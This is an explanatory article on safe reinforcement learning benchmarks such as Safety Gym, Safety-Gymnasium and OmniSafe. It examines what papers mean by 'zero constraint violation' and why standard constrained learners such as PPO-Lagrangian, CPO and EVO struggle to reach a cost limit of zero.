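# Zero constraint violation in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks: what the evidence shows and what it cannot establish

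## Safe reinforcement learning and the environments that test it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to respect constraints, such as staying out of dangerous areas or below a speed limit, once it has learned the task and, in some versions, while it is still learning. Researchers mostly test these methods in simulated environments that record every violation, and some papers report that an agent committed none. "Zero constraint violation" has several competing meanings, all of which depend on what the environment counts as a violation and how the experimenters run and average their tests.

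### One robot, one goal, some hazards

In one example task, a small simulated robot must drive across a flat floor to a marked goal, with circular hazard zones in between. The state is everything in the simulation that affects what happens next, such as the robot's speed and the positions of the robot, goal and hazards. At each time step, the agent chooses an action, which here consists of two numbers, one for driving forwards or backwards and one for turning. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It normally assigns probabilities to the possible actions, and the agent draws one at random according to those probabilities, which lets it try new actions.

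After each action the simulator returns two numbers, a reward and a cost. The reward is higher when the robot moves towards the goal or reaches it. The cost is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard and 0 otherwise, and a step with positive cost is unsafe. An episode is one run from a fresh start to a time limit. A seed is one independent training run with its own random initialisation. Seeds of the same method can produce quite different policies, so experimenters train several.

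One could fold the cost into the reward by subtracting a fixed penalty for every unsafe step. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle wider than its safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued reward and accumulated cost, while with a coefficient of 5 it avoided cost but never learned to earn any reward. Nobody can work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training, which is the main argument for keeping reward and cost separate.

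The usual way to do that is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In symbols, the agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under π, J_c(π) the expected total cost, and d the cost limit, which a human sets. Both are averages over everything random in the problem: the starting layout, the response of the simulator and the policy's own draws.

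Theoretical work usually weights the sum by a discount factor γ, a number just below 1, so that J_c(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] and later steps count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, an unsafe step 500 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.007. Published costs are generally undiscounted sums. Some of the costs in the tables below exceed 900, whereas a discounted sum of zeros and ones at γ = 0.99 cannot exceed 100. A paper may therefore define cost as a discounted sum but report an undiscounted one in its results.

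### Safety Gym and its successors

Before 2019, papers used different environments and ways of scoring, which made methods hard to compare. In November of that year, *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed the constrained formulation as the field's standard and introduced a set of test environments. OpenAI's release post, *Safety Gym* (2019), presented the suite as a measure of progress towards agents that respect constraints during and after training.

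Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels that it must coordinate. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do the tasks. The tasks are Goal (drive to a series of positions), Button (press a series of highlighted buttons) and Push (move a box to a series of positions). In the Goal task, a new goal appears at random as soon as the robot reaches the current one, while the rest of the layout stays the same, so a good policy reaches many goals in an episode.

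The robot must avoid several kinds of object. Hazards are circles on the floor that it can drive through with no physical effect, but doing so incurs cost. Vases are light blocks that the robot must not touch or move, pillars are rigid obstacles, and gremlins are moving objects. In the Button task, pressing the wrong button also incurs cost. By default, Ray and colleagues set the cost to 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source, so the total is the number of unsafe steps. A robot that stays in one hazard for 20 steps gets the same total as a robot that crosses 20 hazards for one step each.

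The policy observes only part of the state, through sensors on the robot (such as an accelerometer and a gyroscope) and a simplified lidar. Real lidar measures distance with laser beams, whereas the simulated version goes through the nearby objects and fills a ring of bins around the robot. Each kind of object has its own ring, so the network receives one set of values for hazards and another for the goal.

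Every episode in the benchmark lasts 1,000 steps and begins with a new random layout. The agent cannot memorise a route because the layouts come from a continuous distribution. Ray and colleagues did not divide the layouts into training and test sets, although their tools allow it, so a standard test uses new layouts from the distribution on which the agent trained.

The environments have three difficulty levels. Level 0 has no unsafe elements and is used for debugging, level 1 has some, and level 2 is dense with them. Combined with three robots and three tasks, these levels give 27 environments, 18 of which have constraints. Each environment's name combines its robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1.

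The environments have no fixed cost limit, because Ray and colleagues regarded it as the designer's choice. They used a limit of 25 in their own experiments, which has since become the usual value. It allows an average of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000, or 2.5% of steps.

Safety Gym soon became outdated because it reached its physics simulator, MuJoCo, through mujoco-py, an interface whose updates and support ended after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite to use MuJoCo directly. It kept the three robots, steadied Point and Car, which had tended to oscillate, and added a racing car and a four-legged "ant". It also added tasks for several agents at once, tasks that supply only camera images, and a family of velocity tasks in which a simulated animal or humanoid earns more reward the faster it runs but incurs a cost of 1 at every step above a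 speed limit. The velocity tasks have no obstacles and little randomness. In the paper's experiments, learners generally stayed within the cost limit on these tasks and varied much more on the navigation tasks. A low cost on a velocity task is therefore weaker evidence than the same cost on PointGoal2.

Other suites fill some of the gaps left by these two. *GUARD* (2023) combines customisable tasks, mostly robot locomotion, with its own implementations of a wide range of learning algorithms. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) describes Bullet-Safety-Gym as a variant of Safety Gym that runs on another simulator, PyBullet, and has more robots and tasks. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is meant for both control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers. Users can query the equations of motion and the constraints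 in symbolic form, and can inject repeatable disturbances into the control inputs, the measurements and the robot's inertial properties. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says these features may make safe-control-gym more suitable than Safety Gym for research on moving from simulation to real robots.

### The two standard learners

Most comparisons include two kinds of safe learner, both built on ordinary methods that ignore safety constraints, chiefly Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). These methods improve a policy in small steps to limit the damage from any one bad update.

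A Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty and adjusts its size during training. The learner maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where d is the cost limit and the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and replaces λ by max(0, λ + α(J_c(π) − d)), where α is a learning rate. The multiplier therefore rises while cost is above the limit and falls, to no lower than zero, while cost is below it. OpenAI illustrated the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. Applying the method to the ordinary learners PPO and TRPO gives PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. The multiplier is adjusted only in response to cost the agent has already incurred,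 so, as Achiam and colleagues point out, the policies produced during training are not guaranteed to meet the limit. In one of their runs, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose too sharply for the multiplier to keep up. Ji and colleagues found that a high α makes training oscillate and a low one slows it down.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) recalculates the trade-off between reward and cost at every update. From a batch of episodes under the current policy, the algorithm estimates how reward and cost would change if the policy shifted a little. It then looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward under two conditions. The estimated cost must not exceed the limit d, and the new policy must lie in a "trust region" around the old one, where the average divergence between their action probabilities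 is at most a small number δ. Solving this problem exactly takes too much computation for a network with thousands of parameters, so the algorithm replaces reward and cost with straight-line approximations, solves the simpler problem, and shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the conditions. If no step in the region appears to satisfy the cost condition, the algorithm ignores reward for that update and tries to lower cost. Achiam and colleagues proved that an exact update leaves the expected cost at no more than d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy for a single step. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the settings that Ji and colleagues used for CPO, the added term is about 1,400ε, so the theorem allows costs well over the limit unless ε is tiny. New work still builds on CPO, for example *Cantelli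 Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

The evidence on whether CPO or Lagrangian methods do better is mixed. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues found that CPO held cost close to the limit on their circle-running and apple-gathering tasks, while cost under a Lagrangian-type method went above and below it. In 2019, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, found the reverse on Safety Gym. They measured how far average cost exceeded the limit of 25, as a share of the excess under plain PPO. Across all 18 constrained environments, the figure was 0.593 for CPO, 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The Lagrangian methods gave up more reward to achieve this, earning 24% and 33% of PPO's reward, compared with 78% for CPO.

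Ray and colleagues infer that their environments are harder than the earlier ones and that CPO's approximation errors matter more there. They also left out a learned model, included in the 2017 version, that predicts whether the robot is about to enter an unsafe state. That omission seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CPO came close to the limit in the 2017 tests even without the model.

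### From a training run to a published table

OmniSafe is an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. One of its documentation pages, *On-Policy Algorithms*, contains both the scripts for a benchmark and the resulting tables. A reader can use the page to trace the cost of PPO-Lagrangian on the task in which a humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit.

For each of five seeds, the script has the agent collect 20,000 steps of experience, enough for 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, then update the policy, and repeat this 500 times, for a total of 10 million steps. During training, the software logs the average reward and cost of recent episodes and saves copies of the policy. A separate script can load a saved policy and run it in new episodes with learning switched off. The table lists an average cost of 5.87, with a standard deviation of 9.46, and an average reward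 of 6,624. Since cost cannot be negative, a spread wider than the average suggests that a minority of high-cost results account for much of the 5.87. Plain PPO had a reward of 9,116 on the same task and a cost of 960, so it broke the speed limit almost all the time.

Figures from a training log measure policies that were still changing. Ray and colleagues, for example, scaled their results against PPO reference values for reward and cost that they averaged over the last five epochs, or rounds of training. Averaging reduces noise, but it combines results from several successive policies into one number. If training ends with an update, the log contains no episodes from the finished policy. A separate evaluation does measure the finished policy, usually over far fewer episodes, but it does not count the unsafe steps taken during training.

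Those earlier steps matter to anyone who wants agents to learn safely in the real world, so Ray and colleagues recommended that papers also report the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. With a cost limit of 25 and 1,000 steps per episode, a run meets the constraint on average if its cost rate is at most 0.025. Over the 10 million steps that they gave Point and Car, that rate still allows 250,000 unsafe steps. They concede that the average can hide a bad beginning in a very long run, and that a run with wild swings can score the same as a steady one.

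Papers often don't state whether the agent chose its actions at random during evaluation. During training, it draws them at random from the probabilities that the policy assigns. An evaluator can keep this randomness or always take the policy's central action, and the results may differ. Near the edge of a hazard, a random draw can move the robot into the hazard when the central action would have kept it out. Removing the randomness can also make results worse, because the robot may then follow the same bad path on every approach. The captions to the cost tables in OmniSafe's documentation and in the paper by Ji and colleagues do not mention which version the evaluators scored.

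The following results are for PointGoal1, the benchmark's version of the robot with a goal and hazards. Both sets use a cost limit of 25. Ji and colleagues based theirs on ten evaluation iterations over several seeds, but do not make clear whether they ran ten per seed or ten in total. The two teams share members, so agreement between their results is not independent confirmation.

| Learner | Reward, Ji and colleagues | Cost, Ji and colleagues | Reward, OmniSafe | Cost, OmniSafe |
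|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 26.32 | 48.20 | 25.44 ± 5.43 | 55.72 ± 35.55 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.46 | 37.62 | 12.96 ± 6.95 | 25.80 ± 34.99 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.99 | 22.87 | 18.51 ± 3.83 | 22.98 ± 8.45 |
| CPO | 20.52 | 27.44 | 20.46 ± 1.38 | 28.84 ± 7.76 |

Only TRPO-Lagrangian is within the cost limit in both sets, and it still takes about 23 unsafe steps per episode. PPO-Lagrangian's two averages differ by 12, which is unsurprising given a standard deviation of 35.

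A claim that one method is safer than another can depend on which implementation of the rival method the researchers ran. When Ji and colleagues ran three implementations of CPO on this task, their own produced 1.10 times the permitted cost, OpenAI's original code 1.99 times and a third library 2.05 times.

Some standard learners in these tables have a cost of exactly zero, even though their limit is 25. On DoggoGoal2, where the four-legged robot has to cross a floor dense with hazards and vases, seven of the eight constrained learners that Ji and colleagues tested had an average cost of 0.00. Their rewards were between 0.02 and 0.09, compared with 42.04 for plain PPO. They incurred no cost because they had barely learned to move towards the goal.

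## What a paper may mean by zero constraint violation

Robots that barely moved on DoggoGoal2 had an average cost of zero, but some authors also report "zero violation" for agents whose average cost is well above zero, as long as it is under the cost limit. Others use the phrase for a proof that no unsafe step can happen.

To compare these claims, let C be the total cost of one episode, normally the number of unsafe steps, and let E[C] be its average over episodes, written J_c(π) in the constrained problem. P(…) is the probability of the event in brackets, and d is again the cost limit.

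### The possible meanings

The most lenient claim is that average cost stays within the limit:

E[C] ≤ d

On this reading, a policy violates the constraint only if its average cost over episodes is too high, so a robot that enters hazards in every episode may still count as having zero violations. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe seven formulations and rank this one among the most popular. They say it is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, which makes Lagrangian methods easy to apply.

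A chance constraint limits how often an episode may go over the limit:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

With ε = 0.05, at least 95% of episodes must have a cost of d or less. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the developer of a self-driving car needs this kind of constraint, because a limit on average cost does not control the probability of an accident. In their example of two routes to a goal, the route with the lower average cost has a longer tail of very high-cost trips, so a driver who chooses by average cost will exceed a catastrophic threshold more often.

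P(C > d) is hard for a learner to work with directly, so Jung and colleagues replace the chance constraint P(C > d) ≤ ε with the equivalent constraint q ≤ d. Here q is the (1 − ε) quantile of C, the smallest cost that at least a share 1 − ε of episodes do not exceed. A stricter constraint uses conditional value at risk (CVaR) and requires the average cost of the worst ε of episodes to be at most d. That average is never below the quantile, so a policy that meets the CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint.

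Both versions still permit unsafe steps in every episode. To rule them out in most episodes, one has to put zero in place of d:

P(C > 0) ≤ δ

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use this form for collision avoidance in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where the robot must stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. They note that this constraint is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. Experimenters can estimate the probability by counting safe episodes. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) report the fraction of episodes with no unsafe step, which they call the safety probability.

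If the experimenters ran N episodes and saw no unsafe step in any of them, they can state that

C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N = 0

This is a fact about N past episodes. It says nothing certain about the next one, however large N is.

The strongest claim is that unsafe steps have probability zero:

P(C > 0) = 0

Mathematicians call such a policy safe "almost surely", meaning with probability one. Some authors instead use the term for staying within a budget, P(C ≤ d) = 1, which permits up to d unsafe steps in every episode.

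Each of these formulas can apply to the final policy alone or to every policy the learner tries during training. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires almost-sure safety even during training. Wagner and colleagues consider only the final policy and assume training happens in simulation, where violations do no harm.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose Policy A takes exactly 20 unsafe steps in every episode. Policy B takes none in 98 of every 100 episodes, but all 1,000 steps are unsafe in the other two. Both have an average cost of 20 per episode, which is within a limit of 25. The numbers are invented, and the table uses them as true long-run frequencies.

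| Claim | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost within the limit | E[C] ≤ 25 | True | True |
| Within the limit in at least 95% of episodes | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.05 | True | True |
| Within the limit in at least 99% of episodes | P(C > 25) ≤ 0.01 | True | False |
| Within the limit almost surely | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | True | False |
| No unsafe step in at least 95% of episodes | P(C > 0) ≤ 0.05 | False | True |
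| No unsafe step almost surely | P(C > 0) = 0 | False | False |

Policy A's safety probability is 0 and Policy B's is 0.98, but which is safer depends on the harm that the cost represents. If each unsafe step wears a motor slightly, Policy A causes predictable wear, while Policy B occasionally destroys the motor. If a single unsafe step is a collision with a person, Policy A injures someone in every episode.

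Policy B could also appear perfectly safe in a short test, since ten episodes would include no unsafe step about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). At ε = 0.05, it satisfies the chance constraint but violates the CVaR constraint, because its worst 5% of episodes have an average cost of 400.

The claims cannot be neatly ranked from weakest to strongest. If Policy B had three bad episodes in a hundred instead of two, its average cost would be 30, above the limit on average cost, but it would still be within the limit in 97% of episodes.

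Real learners can behave like Policy B. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) built a double-pendulum task in which doing well tends to incur safety cost. When trained with a limit on average cost, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to pursue the task from some starting positions and avoid cost from others. Their average costs met the limit, but cost varied widely between episodes, and some of the worst episodes resembled those of plain TRPO.

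### Why a limit of zero is different from a limit of 25

A limit on average cost does guarantee safety in one special case. If expected cost is exactly zero and costs cannot be negative, then unsafe steps have probability zero. The proof is short. When an unsafe step costs 1, any episode that contains one has C ≥ 1. C is therefore never smaller than a variable that equals 1 in episodes with an unsafe step and 0 in all others. The average of that variable is the probability of an unsafe step, which gives

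P(C > 0) ≤ E[C]

If E[C] = 0, the probability on the left must also be zero. Conversely, a total cost that is zero with probability one has an average of zero. The result still holds when unsafe steps cost less than 1, because P(C ≥ a) ≤ E[C]/a for every positive a. It fails if costs can be negative, because a total cost of +1 in half the episodes and −1 in the other half also averages zero.

Wagner and colleagues use this fact to turn the requirement that an agent never enter an unsafe state, with probability one, into a constrained problem with a cost limit of zero. Standard learning algorithms can then be applied to it.

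With a limit of 25, the same inequality shows only that the probability of an unsafe step is at most 25, which is true of any probability. No argument from the limit alone can lower that bound below 1, because Policy A meets the limit and is unsafe in every episode. A limit on the average also does little to control how often an episode's cost exceeds 25. A policy with 26 unsafe steps in 25 of every 26 episodes, and none in the other, has an average cost of 25 but exceeds 25 in 96% of episodes.

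A limit on an average can still guarantee a small probability, but only if the limit is tiny. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with a condition on the probability of being safe at each time step, averaged over the episode. The paper describes this condition as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Policies A and B show why, since both are safe at 98% of their steps. To guarantee that 98% of 1,000-step episodes contain no unsafe step, the condition would have to allow only 0.002% of steps to be unsafe, instead of 2%.

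Whether a positive limit makes sense depends on the application. Wagner and colleagues accept one for gradual costs such as wear or battery use. They argue that no amount of failure is acceptable for collisions, and that a limit of 25 is really an algorithm setting that has become part of the problem definition. Sootla and colleagues prefer almost-sure constraints but concede that these can be too restrictive for some uses.

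Zero expected cost is equivalent to almost-sure safety when it refers to the true expected cost, which nobody can observe. A results table contains an average over some number of episodes. An entry of 0.00 may also have been rounded down from just under 0.005, which is about one unsafe step in 200 episodes.

### Discounting hides late violations

When C is a discounted sum, unsafe steps late in an episode add very little to it. With γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at the end of a 1,000-step episode has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004.

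Discounting can allow a policy that is unsafe for most of an episode to meet a cost limit. Suppose a robot avoids hazards for the first 138 steps of a 1,000-step episode, then drives into one and stays there for the remaining 862. Its discounted cost is 24.98, so it meets a discounted limit of 25 despite being unsafe for 86% of the episode. A robot that is in a hazard only for the last 100 steps has a discounted cost of about 0.007.

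Chance constraints on discounted cost, such as those Jung and colleagues use, have the same weakness. When the limit is exactly zero, discounting makes no difference in principle, because every step keeps some positive weight. In practice, a learner estimates cost from noisy samples, where a contribution of 0.00004 is easily lost. Sootla and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by setting the discount factor for their method's safety cost to one.

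### How unsafe steps are spread within an episode

Policy A's 20 unsafe steps could be 20 brief contacts or one long stay in a hazard. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue that a long violation is usually more harmful than several short ones, and that the agent learns less from it about where the boundary lies. They propose measuring the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

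To calculate it, Eckel and colleagues divide the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes that the learner collects, and average these over the batches. They do this separately for each third of training, and can restrict the average to the worst batches. For Policy A, the result is 0.02 if the 20 unsafe steps come in one run and 0.001 if they are all separate.

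EMCC can differ between methods that have the same cost rate. In one test, the agent had to get as close as possible to the centre of a circular forbidden region with a complicated edge. CPO and WCSAC, a method that constrains CVaR, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, so WCSAC's violations came in much longer runs. Yet CPO had the worse policy after training, with an average cost of 8.28 against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's average cost was 0.01. These figures come from three seeds.

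Dividing by episode length also corrects for episodes that end early. On a task with a hopping robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than another algorithm early in training, partly because its episodes were much shorter, but its EMCC was higher (0.85 versus 0.76).

An unsafe policy can have a low EMCC. On an easier version of the circle task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the forbidden region, spending 9 of 50 steps inside. Because this was the shortest way across, its EMCC of 0.18 was the lowest of any method. EMCC also depends on batch size, because it keeps only the worst episode in each batch. Policy B would score about 0.18 in batches of ten episodes and 0.02 in batches of one. Eckel and colleagues used batches of ten for CPO and one for WCSAC. The larger batches would raise CPO's score, so batch size does not explain why it was lower.

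At zero, EMCC adds nothing to a simple count. It is zero only if no episode contained an unsafe step.

### Methods that track the remaining budget

An ordinary policy chooses its action from the current state, which does not include how much cost it has already incurred. A robot with one unsafe step left in its budget therefore acts just like a robot with 20 left. Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining budget to the state. The budget z starts at d and changes after every step according to

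z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t)/γ

where γ is the discount factor for safety cost. With γ = 1, this simply subtracts each cost as it occurs. Once z falls below zero, the environment replaces the normal reward with a fixed penalty n at every step. All of this happens in a wrapper around the environment, so any ordinary learner, such as PPO, can train on it unchanged.

Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty were infinite, an optimal policy with a finite expected penalty would keep z at or above zero almost surely, because any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected penalty infinite. Real training needs a finite n, so an optimal policy may still exceed the budget occasionally when the gain outweighs the penalty. On the double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some reappeared at values of 10,000 and above, which Sootla and colleagues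 attribute to numerical problems.

"Almost surely safe" here means that an episode's total cost C stays within the budget d with probability 1, or P(C ≤ d) = 1. Policy A would fully meet this definition with a budget of 20, although it does something unsafe in every episode. The main experiments used budgets from 10 to 40. A budget of zero would be the strict case, but the published implementation cannot run with one as written because it divides each cost by the budget.

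The experiments also support a weaker claim than the theorem. On a pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues describe the trained policies as safe "with probability 1" because no test episode in their plots exceeded the limit. They used five seeds and 100 test episodes for each evaluation, which can show that violations are uncommon but not that they have probability zero. In Safety Gym, a few test episodes exceeded the budget of 20. The paper does not address violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), a follow-up, adjusts the starting budget automatically during training to reduce these violations.

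A budget of zero may be impossible to meet in some environments, for example if random disturbances sometimes push the robot into a hazard whatever it does. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes earlier work on learning the minimum safety budget from samples. The guarantees in that work assume a known lower bound on the probability of any transition or damage that can happen. Without such an assumption, a dangerous event could be too rare to appear in any given number of samples.

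### Extreme Value Policy Optimization

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say they provide theoretical and experimental evidence that their method, EVO, achieves zero constraint violations during training. The strength of this claim depends heavily on what "zero constraint violations" means.

EVO builds on CPO and adds a safety margin m, for unusually costly outcomes, to the cost condition on each new policy:

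estimated average cost + m ≤ d

To set the margin, the algorithm collects cost samples above the current average and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare and large values, predicts that the far tails of many distributions have this shape. The margin is a quantile of the fitted distribution. The theory applies to values above a high threshold, and EVO's threshold is only the average. However, Gao and colleagues found that the generalised Pareto distribution fitted their data better than a normal distribution did.

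The algorithm also adjusts which quantile it uses. The margin grows while average cost is above the limit and shrinks, possibly to zero, while it is below. A policy whose average cost is well below the limit can therefore lose its protection against rare, high-cost episodes.

The main experiments cover eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 10 million training steps and six seeds for each method. The graphs show the mean over seeds, with a shaded band for the standard deviation and a dashed line at the cost limit of 25. "Zero violation" here means that the mean cost curve stays below the dashed line. This is the most lenient of the possible meanings, and an agent could meet it while taking 20 unsafe steps in every episode.

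The claim also does not hold throughout training on every task. Gao and colleagues say that on the navigation tasks the initial policy is infeasible, meaning that its average cost is over the limit, so those runs violate the constraint early in training even by the lenient standard. EVO then quickly brings the cost under the limit and keeps it there. On the velocity tasks, the runs that begin within the limit stay within it throughout.

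The theorem behind the "zero-violation guarantee" also concerns average cost. It states that the next policy satisfies

J_c ≤ d − m + e

where J_c is expected discounted cost and e is an upper bound on the error in CPO's approximation. If m is at least as large as e, expected cost is within the limit. This is a real improvement on CPO, whose bound has no m, but the condition is demanding. At EVO's settings, e is the same 1,400ε as in CPO's bound for a full-sized update, with ε again the largest one-step change in expected future cost. A margin that has to fit under a limit of 25 can cover this only if ε is below about 0.018.

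A second theorem gives an upper bound on P(C > d), the probability that an individual episode's cost exceeds the limit. The bound is generally positive, so it does not rule out violations. Gao and colleagues conclude that EVO is less likely to violate the limit than methods based on average cost. However, their proof compares upper bounds for the two approaches, and a lower upper bound does not establish a lower probability.

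An appendix comes closer to measuring violations by episode. It divides each method's average return by its violation rate (the proportion of training episodes with a violation) plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. The paper gives only the normalised scores, so readers cannot recover the rates. On PointGoal1, EVO scores 0.275 and CPO 0.175. The five methods' scores add up to 1, which suggests that the authors divided each by the total. If so, EVO's original score was only about 1.6 times that of CPO, which exceeded the limit on this task. If EVO had had no violating episodes, its denominator would have been close to zero and its score many times higher.

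Gao and colleagues also ran EVO with other cost limits, including 0 and 35. The run with a limit of zero is the most relevant to the strict meaning, because an expected cost of exactly zero would mean that unsafe steps have probability zero. They say EVO effectively satisfied the different limits while maintaining performance. They present the result as a plot and do not report how many steps were unsafe or how many episodes had no unsafe steps, so it is unclear whether the cost reached zero or only came close.

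## Why a cost limit of zero does not by itself produce zero violations

A cost limit of zero defines which policies are acceptable, but it does not help the algorithm find one. An expected cost of exactly zero would rule out unsafe steps. However, *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the cost limit was lowered from 25 to 0 in Safety Gym, none of the standard learners tested settled on a policy without violations.

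### Cost arrives too late

A robot that misses a hazard by a centimetre has a cost of zero, the same as a robot that stays a metre away, so the learner gets no information from a near miss. Ma and colleagues point out that the learner must collect many dangerous samples before it can estimate which actions lead to danger. *Trial without Error* (2017) concludes that an agent that avoids catastrophic actions only after trying them cannot learn a task without any catastrophes.

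An unsafe step often results from an earlier mistake. When the controls set forces rather than positions, a fast robot may enter a hazard many steps after the last action that could have prevented it, and the learner has to trace the cost back through those steps. Unsafe steps are also rare in the navigation tasks. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes the costs in these tasks as sparsely activated, and Wagner and colleagues give this as a reason why perfect safety is harder to reach there.

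### A safe policy stops producing the signal

The problem gets worse as the agent improves. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) notes that feedback about safety becomes sparse as violations become rare.

Wagner and colleagues update their policies after each batch of 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes. If a policy is already safe in 98% of episodes, about two-thirds of its batches (0.98²⁰) will contain no unsafe step. Every measured cost in those batches is zero, so the cost gradient (the direction in which to change the policy to alter its cost) is also zero if it is estimated only from measured costs. The update then follows reward alone, which in a navigation task may mean cutting closer to the hazards. Most of the other batches contain a single unsafe episode, which gives a very noisy estimate of how to reduce cost. Many learners also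 train a second network to predict future cost. This network can retain some information about past danger, but it too has few recent unsafe episodes to learn from.

Older experiments show that a trained agent can return to catastrophic actions. In *Trial without Error*, after an agent had mastered the video game Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action still varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3 as training continued. Tests with learning switched off and with random action choice removed suggested that forgetting was the cause. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) describes the same effect in agents that learn from a store of past experience. Once the catastrophic episodes drop out of the store, nothing prevents the policy from returning to that behavior, even if the penalty was large.

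Wagner and colleagues saw milder relapses on Car Circle, where a car earns reward for driving fast around a circle but must stay inside a boundary. Policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became temporarily unsafe again. The update does not measure how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe.

### A multiplier that can only rise

A Lagrangian method's penalty λ falls only when measured cost is below the limit. With a limit of zero that never happens, because cost cannot be negative. After K updates, the penalty is

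λ_K = λ_0 + α(Ĵ₁ + Ĵ₂ + … + Ĵ_K)

where α is the multiplier's learning rate and Ĵ_k the average cost measured in batch k. The final penalty thus depends on how much cost the agent happened to incur over the whole of training, whatever the current policy needs. A run with a bad beginning keeps a heavy penalty for good. Wagner and colleagues add that the result is very sensitive to the starting value, since a small one can permit unsafe behaviour and a large one can make the agent permanently overcautious.

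Their results fit this account. In the Hopper Velocity task, a one-legged robot must not exceed a speed limit. With a cost limit of zero, TRPO-Lagrangian's safety probability on this task was 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across five seeds. Three completely safe runs and two completely unsafe ones would give about the same figures.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that noise is not the only source of the difficulty. For a fixed policy with average cost c, the method minimises λ(d − c) over penalties λ between 0 and some maximum. When the cost limit d is 0, any positive cost, however small, makes the maximum penalty optimal. If the cost is exactly zero, every penalty is equally good, so a moderate penalty is never the unique optimum.

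The penalty may also have to be enormous. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a value above which reducing cost always takes priority over increasing reward:

λ > R_max / ((1 − γ) · γ^T · H · P)

R_max is the largest reward, H is the smallest non-zero difference between two costs, P is the smallest probability of reaching a state in the samples, and T is a time step in the episode. With R_max = 1, H = 1, γ = 0.99 and P = 0.001, the penalty threshold is 100,000 at the first step and about 15 million at step 500. A smaller penalty may well be enough in practice, but the threshold grows without limit as the dangerous state becomes rarer.

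Theoretical guarantees are also weaker at zero. Convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods commonly assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit. No policy can have a cost below zero, so the condition always fails when the limit is zero. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses the condition to guarantee that the ideal multiplier is finite. At a limit of zero, a finite multiplier may still exist, but this guarantee no longer applies. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs problems without Slater's condition in which no method that learns from data collected by a different policy can ensure zero constraint violation. These deliberately difficult problems do not show that any particular robot task is impossible.

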